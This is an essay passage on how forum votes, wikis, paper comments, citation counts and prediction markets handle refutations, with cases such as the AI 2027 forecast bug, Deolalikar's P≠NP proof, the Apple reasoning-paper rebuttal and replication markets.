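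Both sides now reject arguing from a simple count of functions, but they still disagree about what training favours. A year after Carlsmith's report came out, one researcher who takes scheming seriously reviewed it on LessWrong and wrote that the earlier discussion had been full of bad arguments.

Belrose and Pope's post has nearly 200 comments and a score of around 100, far below the score of "AGI Ruin". It's hard to say what score the post deserved, because voters had to use one number to judge a valid objection, an overstated conclusion and a rebuttal in the comments.

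### A dispute from 2026

Early in 2026, newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its forecasts. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that such articles contained substantial errors about what the project's members had said and believed. Part of the confusion dates from 2025, when many people assumed the year in the title was the team's median forecast.

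By the summer the argument had moved to how much AI already speeds up programmers at AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the team proposes a simple forecast based on this speed-up, which it calls uplift. If programmers work $u$ times as fast with AI as without it, the forecast assumes that $u-1$ keeps doubling at a steady rate. The time until uplift reaches a level $U$ that corresponds to full automation is then

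$$D\times\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1},$$

where $D$ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates are $u=2$, $U=20$ and $D=5$ months, which gives about 21 months.

The dispute is over $u$, the uplift from AI. Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave a geometric mean of 4, but employees may overestimate how much their own tools help. METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. With the same $U$ and $D$, full automation is about 13 months away if the uplift is 4 and about 44 months away if it is 1.04.

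Kokotajlo's estimate lies between the two, and he treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Nobody seriously disputes that the answer depends on this measurement. A study that avoided both biases would narrow the range, but more votes on the forecast wouldn't.

### Whether the forums favour alarm and insiders

Critics of LessWrong and the EA Forum often say that alarming posts and well-known members get upvotes regardless of merit. Some of these scores fit that view. "AGI Ruin" and *AI 2027*, both alarming, scored far above Belrose and Pope's post. Christiano's dissent scored as high as "AGI Ruin", but he is one of the best-known insiders.

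titotal's record is harder to explain this way. He is openly sceptical about AI doom and has written a post arguing that most smart and skilled people are outside these communities. Yet when his critique stood at 273 on LessWrong and 213 on the EA Forum, Zvi remarked that both scores were higher than any post of his own had ever received. An earlier post by titotal, which used chess to question whether intelligence can overcome a large disadvantage in resources, reached 327.

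Titotal's other posts scored much lower. The 17 posts on his LessWrong page have scores from 5 to 376, with a median of 70. Judging by their titles, seven test a specific technical claim or forecasting tool connected with AI risk, and their median is 152. Another five argue about AI risk more generally, for example that AI systems won't be fanatical maximisers, and their median is 22.

This suggests that LessWrong's voters reward sceptics' detailed technical work much more than their broader arguments. Twelve posts by one writer aren't enough to establish this, and the technical posts may simply have been better. Voters may hold alarming posts to a lower standard, but testing that would require comparing the scores of alarming and reassuring posts of similar quality, as judged by people who didn't know the scores.

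Forecasting models have also erred in the reassuring direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which strongly influenced theirs. Correcting some of its main parameters moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. If the forums favour alarm, corrections like that should get more votes than corrections like titotal's, but nobody seems to have compared them.

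### The refutations that are missing

These disputes are a biased sample because they are all well known. Suppose the forums have received 50 valid refutations of popular posts and voters ranked ten of them high. Someone who lists the famous disputes will find those ten and perhaps one or two of the rest, and will conclude that valid refutations are usually ranked high.

A good refutation of *AI 2027* almost went unwritten. At first, titotal planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and examined the code only because the story kept spreading. The same bug would probably have remained in a less popular post. The Reddit user ran the nanosecond test first, but it reached most forum readers only because titotal repeated it in a long post.

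Sceptics also have less reason to write. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has a strong motive to spend months on the subject, while someone who finds the idea silly usually works on other things. titotal made this argument in "Motivation gaps", a post about why so much criticism of effective altruism is hostile and lazy. This difference in motivation would leave the forums with careful arguments for AI risk and careless ones against it, and voters who marked down the careless ones would be judging them correctly.

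Some potential critics may also keep quiet because they don't want to undermine a message they support. One LessWrong commenter found the defence of the timelines model unsatisfying but was "kind of split" about the critique. He thought the forecast had at least been good propaganda, and worried that nitpicking might unfairly discredit its main message. He posted his criticism anyway, and another commenter told him that a worthy goal doesn't justify misleading people.

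LessWrong users have tried to find objections that votes have not surfaced. One asked others to name posts with more than about 75 karma to which they had a strong but little-known objection. At least one reply discussed how vote weights had inflated newer scores instead of identifying a flawed argument. Such requests also depend on people who already know of an objection and are still active on the site.

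A better study would start by finding errors. Researchers could draw a random sample of popular posts that contain checkable claims and pay specialists to check them without seeing the comments. For each error, they would then record whether anyone had pointed it out, when, and how the objection scored. They would also count errors that nobody had noticed. If they had sampled *AI 2027* in its first weeks, for example, these would have included the speed-up bug.

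## Wikis and comments on papers

titotal needed a long post and hundreds of upvotes to bring the faults in the *AI 2027* model to most forum readers' attention. A critic on Wikipedia or under a preprint needs no votes. Anyone can correct a sentence in most Wikipedia articles or write an objection below a paper. Whether that changes anything depends on who reads the objection and whether they can act on it.

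### How Wikipedia settles a technical dispute

Suppose a Wikipedia article gives the wrong running time for an algorithm. An editor corrects it and cites a textbook. If another editor undoes the change, the two should discuss it on the article's talk page. If they still can't agree, they can ask for a third opinion or open a request for comment, which invites other editors to join the discussion. An uninvolved editor may then judge the consensus from that discussion.

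Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, that editor is supposed to weigh the quality of the arguments rather than count votes, and "I just like it" usually carries no weight. Editors can hold straw polls, but a poll doesn't replace discussion. Practice may differ from the policy. In a 2008 Wikipedia discussion of the policy, one editor complained that people used consensus to vote on content.

Three content rules limit what editors can argue about:

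- Verifiability: readers must be able to check a statement against a reliable published source.
- No original research: editors can't add their own findings, or combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.
- Neutral point of view: an article gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

Together, these rules require editors to decide only whether reliable sources accept a proof, which is easier than deciding whether it is correct. Someone who knows no representation theory can't judge Distler and Garibaldi's argument against Lisi, but can find out whether physicists have published a reply to it. This partly avoids the problem of voters who can't follow a refutation, but it makes Wikipedia depend on its sources being right.

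### Accurate articles and missing refutations

Wiki editing works well on settled topics. In 2014 Kräenbring and colleagues compared Wikipedia's information on 100 drugs with standard pharmacology textbooks. They rated Wikipedia 99.7% accurate but only about 84% complete. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, the reviewers found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three. They found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. Britannica disputed the study's methods.

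Both studies are old, and they tested Wikipedia on knowledge already established in textbooks or among experts. They can't show how Wikipedia handles a claim that most experts believe but a new argument has refuted.

Wikipedia's sourcing rules make it hard to include such an argument. Anyone could run the *AI 2027* code and confirm that it gave odd research speed-ups for past years, but an editor who added that result to an article would be doing original research. Editors normally couldn't cite titotal's post either, because Wikipedia accepts self-published work mainly from experts whom independent publishers have already published. They may have to wait for a journal or newspaper to cover a correct refutation before they can add it.

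Wikipedia editors can still do routine calculations, such as converting units, and they can agree to remove a doubtful claim even if it has a source. An unpublished refutation can therefore sometimes get a false statement removed, but the refutation itself can't go in until it has been published elsewhere. This is a sensible rule for an encyclopedia, since editors would otherwise have to assess amateur disproofs of relativity.

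### Comments below papers

bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, have a comment section for each preprint, where readers can post objections without formally publishing them. Carneiro and colleagues reported in 2023 that only about 7% of the preprints posted on the two servers in 2020 had received a comment by March 2021. Half of the comments they examined had 43 words or fewer. The comments most often contained criticism, corrections or suggestions, so they were often useful.

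For the other 93%, a reader can't tell whether people checked the preprint and found nothing wrong or nobody checked it. Some critics write to the authors privately or post on social media, so later readers of the preprint won't see their objections.

PubPeer is a site where people can comment on any published paper, anonymously if they like. Many comments point out duplicated or altered images, which other readers can check by eye. But PubPeer can't correct a paper, and the journals that can are often slow to act. In 2021 José Luis Ortega estimated that journals had issued a correction, retraction or other notice for only about a fifth of the PubPeer papers whose problems deserved one. That estimate depends on his judgment of which problems were serious enough.

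Many machine-learning conferences use OpenReview for peer review, and some let anyone read the reviews and the authors' replies and add comments while a paper is still under consideration. These comments reach the people deciding whether to accept the paper, so a good objection can lead them to reject it. After a paper is accepted, nobody has to respond to new objections, which is one reason some researchers have proposed a conference track for refutations.

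### A claimed proof that P differs from NP

Comments can work much better than this when enough experts care about the claim. On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, emailed 22 people a paper of about 100 pages claiming to prove that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether they are equal.

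One recipient of the paper, who writes for the blog Computational Complexity (2010), almost immediately noticed a line that seemed to assume every fast algorithm must work in a certain way. He had seen this mistake in many failed proofs, so he filed the paper with them and expected to hear no more about it.

Two days later the technology site Slashdot linked to the paper, and the computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote about it on his blog. By Monday 9 August, Lipton and Regan (2010) had collected a first list of specific objections from readers in *Issues in the Proof That P≠NP*. Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both Fields Medalists, joined the discussion. The comment threads soon ran to hundreds of entries, so participants set up a wiki to keep track of the objections.

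Some of the most useful objections were tests that a reader could apply without checking all 100 pages. Deolalikar wrote about $k$-SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". He argued that $k$-SAT is hard because of how its solutions are arranged, for example in clusters that are far apart.

But replacing each "or" with "exclusive or" turns the conditions into linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. Commenters showed that the solutions to these easy problems can be arranged in the same way. A proof based only on the arrangement would therefore wrongly imply that these problems are hard too.

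The computer scientist Ryan Williams found a similar test within $k$-SAT. Given a formula with a known solution, the test swaps $x_i$ with "not $x_i$" wherever the solution makes $x_i$ true. The new formula's solutions are exactly as far apart as the old ones, but setting every variable to false now solves it. An algorithm that tries this first will solve the new formula at once, so the distances between solutions can't be what makes a formula hard. Deolalikar's argument also used probability distributions over the solutions, so there was some doubt about whether the test fully applied to it.

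On 12 August Neil Immerman, an expert on the branch of logic that the proof used, identified two false assertions. Deolalikar had described P in a logical language and then restricted that language by assuming that each step of a computation ignores the order of the variables and only needs to record facts about single items, not relations between several. In *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*, Lipton (2010) printed a letter in which Immerman explained that the restricted language no longer covers all of P. One commenter added that it can't even express whether a number is odd or even. At best, then, the proof showed that a very weak class of algorithms can't solve $k$-SAT.

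Two other specialists had already raised similar points on the wiki. Their agreement was better evidence than three upvotes would have been, because each had worked through the argument and written down what was wrong.

Two days after Immerman's letter, Tao identified what he considered the fundamental problem. The proof depended on whether a distribution over solutions could be described with relatively few parameters, but it didn't make clear which variables the description could include. A fast algorithm may use helper variables, and leaving them out can greatly increase the number of parameters needed.

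For example, suppose 100 bits are random except that the number of ones must be even. The last bit then depends on all the other 99, so a table giving its value for every combination needs $2^{99}$ rows. If helper variables record whether the running total is odd or even, each one depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so about a hundred tables with four rows each are enough.

In a comment on *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old* (Lipton and Regan, 2010), Tao wrote that Deolalikar seemed to have proved only that descriptions with and without helper variables differ, which can be proved in half a page. Tao thought Deolalikar would probably have found the problem himself by writing down a precise definition. The logician Alasdair Urquhart had made a similar complaint in *P NP buzz* (Urquhart, 2010), a mailing list message. He wrote that about three quarters of the paper was general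 remarks or known material, and that the section containing the proof was far from rigorous.

Tao's comment was a reply to someone called vloodin, who disagreed with the blog's hosts about which error was fatal. Vloodin thought that Deolalikar could repair the fault Immerman had found but not the confusion over variables. Tao was inclined to agree. The hosts replied that they had followed vloodin's comments carefully, although they didn't know who vloodin was. A karma system might have given such a user very little vote weight.

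The discussion also reached an explicit verdict. *Deolalikar Responds to Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (Lipton, 2010) asked separately whether the proof worked after minor changes, whether it worked after major changes, and whether the general strategy had any hope. On 11 August, the answers to the first two questions were "No" and "Probably not", and the third was still open. After Immerman's letter, the second answer also became "No". A score can't show both that a proof has been rejected and that some of its ideas may still be useful.

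Deolalikar did not concede. He posted a three-page synopsis, said he had resolved the logical issues, and promised a full version for peer review. A month later, a commenter on *An Update on Vinay Deolalikar's Proof* (Lipton, 2010) pointed out that he still hadn't withdrawn the claim. Wikipedia editors had meanwhile merged the article about him into the one on the problem, according to a notice on *Talk:P versus NP problem*. They were deciding whether he needed his own article, which didn't require them to judge the proof.

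The case shows how well open comments can work, but few papers get this much attention. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* explains that computer scientists usually groan when they receive such a claim, and that this one stood out because Deolalikar was an established researcher with new ideas. Even then, the recipient who spotted a likely flaw on the first day put the paper away until the news spread. In *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later* (Lipton, 2011), Lipton was amazed at the power of the crowd but noted that people online want quick reactions and that it is very hard to explain a new proof to people in another field.

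### A joke rebuttal of an Apple paper

Fifteen years later, a rebuttal with serious errors spread faster than its corrections. In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested AI "reasoning" models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. The models' accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles became large enough, and the researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limitations.

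One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, answered within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and the first version listed it as lead author. One of the rebuttal's objections was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, and Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to find one.

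The second main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi failures came from a limit on how much text a model could produce. The first version of the rebuttal assumed that a model had to write out its complete list of moves again at every step. At about 10 tokens per move (a token is a short piece of text), a solution with $M$ moves would then take

$$10(1+2+\dots+M)=5M(M+1)$$

tokens. But the models mostly gave just one final list, which takes only about $10M$. The table compares the two, and Apple's limit for the main models was about 64,000 tokens.

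| Disks | Moves | Tokens if the list is repeated at every step | Tokens for one final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 20,160 | 630 |
| 7 | 127 | 81,280 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 326,400 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 84 million | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 336 million | 81,910 |

The mistaken assumption made the text limit look like a nearly perfect explanation for the models' failures, because it implied that they would run out of space at seven disks, close to where they began to fail. With the correct calculation, they have enough space for 12.

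After commenters pointed this out, Lawsen corrected the calculation in a new version but kept the conclusion. He now argued that models chose to stop early, and quoted output in which one said it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. In a footnote he said that the mistaken assumption had come from a human who reviewed a draft. Claude had correctly assumed in its draft that the text grew in proportion to the number of moves.

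In a reply to critics that they added to their paper, Shojaee and colleagues gave good evidence against the new explanation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, whereas a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

They also dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. In their reply, they described these puzzles as less suitable for testing planning, but didn't say outright that they were impossible. They argued that the change didn't matter much, because most models already failed with three pairs.

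An independent test supported each side on one point. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to remove length as an obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. Apple's researchers had tested other models, so these results don't show how those models would have performed.

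Lawsen had meant the rebuttal as a joke, as he told readers in an essay. The Decoder reported that he found the rebuttal's spread "kind of scary". A researcher had told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about the same quality. Kellogg (2025) quotes his reaction, "That's when I realised I'd messed up", in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*.

By then the press was covering the rebuttal. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* presented it as a new paper in the debate. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* described it as Anthropic's official response. RCR Wireless later added a correction but kept the headline, with an asterisk. In November 2025, five months after the joke, Shin (2025) wrote up a journal club that had discussed the rebuttal as genuine research from Anthropic. A colleague at Anthropic alerted him, and he corrected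 the post six days after publishing it.

People who disliked the rebuttal also tended to judge it as a whole. Gary Marcus called it an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. That is a fair description of the token calculation, but the rebuttal's point about impossible puzzles was correct.

### Why one discussion worked better

Written objections partly worked in both cases. Readers quickly found the errors in Lawsen's rebuttal and he revised it, and Apple's researchers changed their experiments. But many people who had seen the rebuttal never saw the corrections.

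Part of the reason is where the objections appeared. People following Deolalikar's proof could find the claim, the objections and the replies together on a few blogs and one wiki. The Apple rebuttal spread through social media posts and news articles, and a correction to the paper didn't change any of them. Wikipedia's sourcing rules might not have helped, because for a while an editor could have cited a trade publication for the claim that Anthropic had answered Apple.

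The two claims also had to be refuted differently. A single irreparable gap defeats a proof, so Deolalikar's critics had to point to a page and explain what was wrong with it. Apple's paper combined many measurements with a broad conclusion about reasoning. The impossible puzzles invalidated some of the measurements, but a reader who already doubted the conclusion could easily think they refuted the whole paper.

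The audiences differed too. The people who settled whether Deolalikar's proof was correct were mostly specialists with no strong reason to want it to fail. Many people who shared the Apple rebuttal had already taken a side on whether AI can reason, and few had checked the arithmetic. Two famous cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

### Whether refuted papers lose citations

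Most refuted papers never become news, but their citations give a rough idea of whether researchers notice the refutation. A citation resembles an upvote in some ways. It usually signals that a paper was useful or relevant, it brings the paper more readers, and the citation count doesn't distinguish approval from criticism.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations to 80 papers from psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments had been repeated by three large projects. A paper counted as replicated if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Papers that failed to replicate had about 16 more citations per year than those that replicated. The gap didn't change significantly after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed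 papers mentioned the failure.

They suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results, which would then attract more citations despite being less likely to be true. They acknowledge that their data fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, disputed the result. Like Gwern's model of LessWrong scores, the original analysis assumed that the variance equals the average. The average was 438 citations and the variance was 504,639, more than a thousand times as large. Raff used a model that allows for a larger variance and treats each field separately, and found no relationship between replication and citations in the three original fields. In medicine and machine learning, papers that replicated had more citations.

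The point about variance is weaker than it looks, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's analysis of total citations used robust standard errors, which largely correct for it. The choice of papers may matter more. Raff found 139 papers in their data and couldn't work out how they had arrived at 80. They probably used only papers for which experts had bet on whether the result would replicate. The economics and general science projects covered 39 papers, which leaves 41 from psychology in the smaller sample and 100 in the larger one. If the result depends on leaving out 59 psychology papers, it isn't very robust. The safest conclusion is that citations are a poor guide to whether a result in these fields will replicate, and that it is uncertain whether more-cited results are less likely to do so.

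Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5–9% compared with a successful one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They modelled how each paper's citations normally rise and fall with age, then compared its citations after the failed replication with what the model predicted had there been no failure. Citations were 14% lower on average, at about 21 per year instead of 24, and the gap grew over time.

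The two results are compatible. Clark and colleagues estimate that detecting the immediate drop reliably takes about 100 failed papers, and von Hippel had fewer, since the 98 articles included successes. But Clark and colleagues' main analysis had no comparison group, so some of the decline could have another cause, such as growing doubts about a whole line of research.

Economics looks worse. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments on its own papers between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and the original papers lost no citations even when a comment found substantial problems. In a survey by the same team, the original authors and their critics often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood, so some of the papers may have deserved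 their later citations.

Retraction has a much larger effect. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut a paper's citations by more than half in the following years. Part of the difference could be that a retraction notice appears on the paper itself, while readers have to look for failed replications and critical comments. Journals also often retract papers for fraud, which gives researchers a stronger reason to stop citing them.

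## Prediction markets and bets on technical claims

A scientist who fails to replicate a psychology paper can expect its citations to fall by about 14%, but gains little from that. In a prediction market, they could earn money by betting against the result. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens, so people can read the price as a probability.

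Suppose a contract pays $1 if an independent laboratory reproduces a finding, and it costs 60 cents. Chen and Pennock explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* (2010) that traders expect to profit by buying if they think the chance is higher than the price implies, and by selling if they think it is lower. Someone who puts the chance at 75% expects to make 15 cents on each contract. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody wants to bet more at the current price. The final price is roughly an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted toward those who bet more.

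### One trade, step by step

On an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller, and a question about a single preprint may interest only one person. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market in which software takes the other side of every trade. The market always has a current forecast. Anyone can replace it, on condition that they pay what the old forecast earns and collect what the new one earns. In the logarithmic version, a trader who changes the probability of the outcome that actually happens from $r_{\text{old}}$ to $r_{\text{new}}$ makes a profit of

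$$b\ln\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}},$$

which is a loss if they moved the forecast the wrong way. The constant $b$ sets the size of the stakes.

Traders normally see this as buying shares. If they hold $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ shares in total, the software calculates

$$C=b\ln\left(e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}+e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}\right),\qquad \text{price of "no"}=\frac{e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}+e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}},$$

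and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises $C$.

Suppose a claim trades at 90%, so "no" costs 10 cents, and $b$ is $100. A trader who has read the paper is 80% sure the claim is false. The table shows three trades they could make.

| Price of "no" after the trade | Shares bought | Cost | Profit if the claim is false | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 220 | $59 | $161 | $117 |
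| 80 cents | 358 | $150 | $208 | $136 |
| 95 cents | 514 | $289 | $225 | $122 |

The trader should expect the most profit from moving the price to exactly 80 cents, their own probability, because they expect to gain on each share they buy below that price and lose on each share they buy above it.

This holds for someone who trades once. Chen and Pennock point out that a trader who can come back later might first mislead other people by pushing the price the wrong way, then profit from correcting them.

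A sponsor also has to cover the software's losses, which can be at most $b\ln 2$ with two outcomes and a starting price of 50%, or about $69 here. Chen and Pennock call the choice of $b$ more art than science. A smaller $b$ lowers this limit but lets a few dollars swing the price, while a large one makes the price barely respond to trades.

### Pay for disagreeing with the crowd

The reward for correcting a price grows with the crowd's error. Someone who knows that a claim at 90% is false can buy the first "no" share for about 10 cents and later collect a dollar. At 99%, the share would cost about a cent. With $b$ at $100, a trader who is certain can make up to about $69 by correcting a price of 50%, $230 at 90% and $461 at 99%.

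Karma works in almost the opposite way, because voters gain or lose nothing whether they are right or wrong. In the earlier example, 30 newcomers upvoted a sound refutation, four high-karma users strongly downvoted it, and its author lost 10 points. Even if everyone later accepted the refutation, the author would regain those points only if people returned to the thread and voted again.

Markets also let people abstain. When only a fifth of voters could follow a refutation, the guesses of the other four fifths cancelled out the knowledge of those who could. Traders who can't follow it have a reason not to bet, and those who bet on surface cues anyway lose money to the traders who understand it. The price can still be wrong, since the people who understand may have little money and confident people who don't may have a lot. The market also needs somebody to eventually rule on the claim so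 that bets can be settled.

### Markets on replications

Replication projects provide such rulings. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. A replication again counted as successful if it found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. In each of two rounds, just under 50 people traded with $100 each, and nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to run.

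Teams finished 41 of the replications in time, and 16 succeeded. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the market was right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. A survey of the same people before trading was right 58% of the time, and weighting their answers by self-rated expertise lowered this to 50%. But predicting that every replication would fail would have been right 61% of the time, so the market beat this very crude rule by four studies.

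*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these data with data from three similar projects, for a total of 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half replicated, so guessing the same outcome every time would be right about half the time. The markets correctly predicted 75 outcomes (73%) and the surveys 68 (66%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

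The counts imply that the market and the survey predicted different outcomes for only 11 findings, and that the market was right about nine of them, which is a small point in its favour. The markets' average error, measured as the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was also significantly lower, at 0.384 against 0.423 for the survey.

The market prices were too optimistic, averaging 63% when 49% of findings replicated. Low prices predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted success. Only three of the 31 findings that traders expected to fail replicated, while about a third of those they expected to succeed failed to replicate.

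The newest large test comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to assess the credibility of social science. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, which the researchers tested against 37 new replications. One team collected forecasts through markets and paid surveys. The other, repliCATS, had small groups estimate privately, read each other's reasons, discuss them and estimate again.

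Structured discussion did about as well as betting. The market team classified 73% of the findings correctly and the discussion groups 68%, with overlapping ranges of estimates. When one finding replicated and another didn't, each team's forecasts ranked the one that replicated higher 76% of the time. The programme successfully replicated 49% of the 164 papers it tested, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

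*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), a smaller recent test, found a weaker correlation between prices and outcomes, 0.43 compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. With 28 studies, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.69. Traders were again too optimistic, expecting 70% of the studies to replicate when 57% did.

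Forecasting accuracy may also depend on how familiar the question is. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes an earlier project in which traders forecast 22 tests of whether established theories applied in new settings. The markets and surveys were each right only half the time. Judging a new argument about AI seems more like forecasting those tests than forecasting whether a published experiment will replicate.

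### What the money adds

Gordon and colleagues also turned each survey answer in the pooled data into a yes-or-no vote and used the share of "yes" votes as the forecast. The votes were private and came from people who had read about the study. The forecast's average error was 0.39, almost the same as the market's 0.384 after two weeks of trading. This comparison matters more for forums than the one with average survey answers.

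This suggests that a site could get much of a market's benefit by asking a better question and hiding the answers until people have voted. It isn't evidence that forum voting works, because these voters answered a precise question about truth, couldn't see a running total and answered about nearly every study, and none of that is true of upvoting.

An even simpler method is to predict that a finding will replicate only if its original p-value was 0.005 or less. This would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market. Findings that met this threshold replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest about 28%.

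Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, turned this idea into a statistical model that estimates how large true effects tend to be in a field, then calculates how likely a result of a given strength is to replicate. They compared its forecasts with market prices for 70 studies using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

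| Forecast | Economics | Psychology | Social science | All three, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.188 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.216 |
| Market | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.190 | 0.220 |

The overall difference is too small to show that the model is better. But the traders could use the same p-values and their own knowledge of the subject, and still didn't clearly beat it. They seem to have added little to what a careful reader could get from the statistics. Arguments about AI risk have no p-values, so a market on them would have to rely on the kind of judgement that added little here.

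Markets may be more useful for deciding what to check. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 studies would replicate. The traders knew that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the other 17 chosen at random. Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced.

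The random choice gives people a reason to bet honestly on studies in the middle. Without it, nobody would earn anything by trading on a study that the team was unlikely to select. Each study in the middle had a 2-in-17 chance of being selected, so the team multiplied payouts on the two it selected by 8.5, which made a bet on any study worth the same on average. A forum could use the same design to price a hundred technical claims and pay specialists to check only ten.

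### LK-99

In July 2023, researchers in Seoul posted preprints claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. No known material does this. People were soon betting on whether anyone would replicate the result, with play money on sites such as Manifold and real money on sites such as Polymarket.

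Prediction market prices rose at the start of August, after a Chinese laboratory posted a video of a flake partly lifting off a magnet and a physicist in California published calculations that many readers took as support for superconductivity. Over the next two weeks, more laboratories made the material and found no superconductivity, and prices fell. Researchers traced a sudden drop in resistance to a copper sulphide impurity, which changes structure at about the same temperature. Ordinary magnetism explained the partial levitation.

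The markets gave non-specialists a quick summary of confusing news, and the summary changed when the evidence did. This makes them better than an upvote score, which still includes the votes people cast when they were excited. But the refutation came from laboratories, and the market price could not show what was wrong with the samples.

Trading also rewarded people who bought into a false claim early and sold at the peak, because until a contract pays out, its value depends on what other traders will believe next. A market that settles in two years can therefore suffer from something like herding in the meantime.

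### Forecasts of a proof

The LK-99 traders were judging an announced result. Forecasting whether someone will achieve a result is a different task, because the answer depends on how hard people are trying and on what they have not yet published.

Such forecasts can miss badly, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that on Metaculus, where users submit forecasts instead of trading, the central estimate for when the hypothesis would be resolved was 2035 only days before the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced, on 20 November 2026, a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. A month before the announcement, Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

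The forecasters' error was a little smaller than the 2035 median makes it appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. The estimate had already moved from the 2040s since July. A median of 2035 also allows some chance of an early proof, and one event can't show whether that chance was too low.

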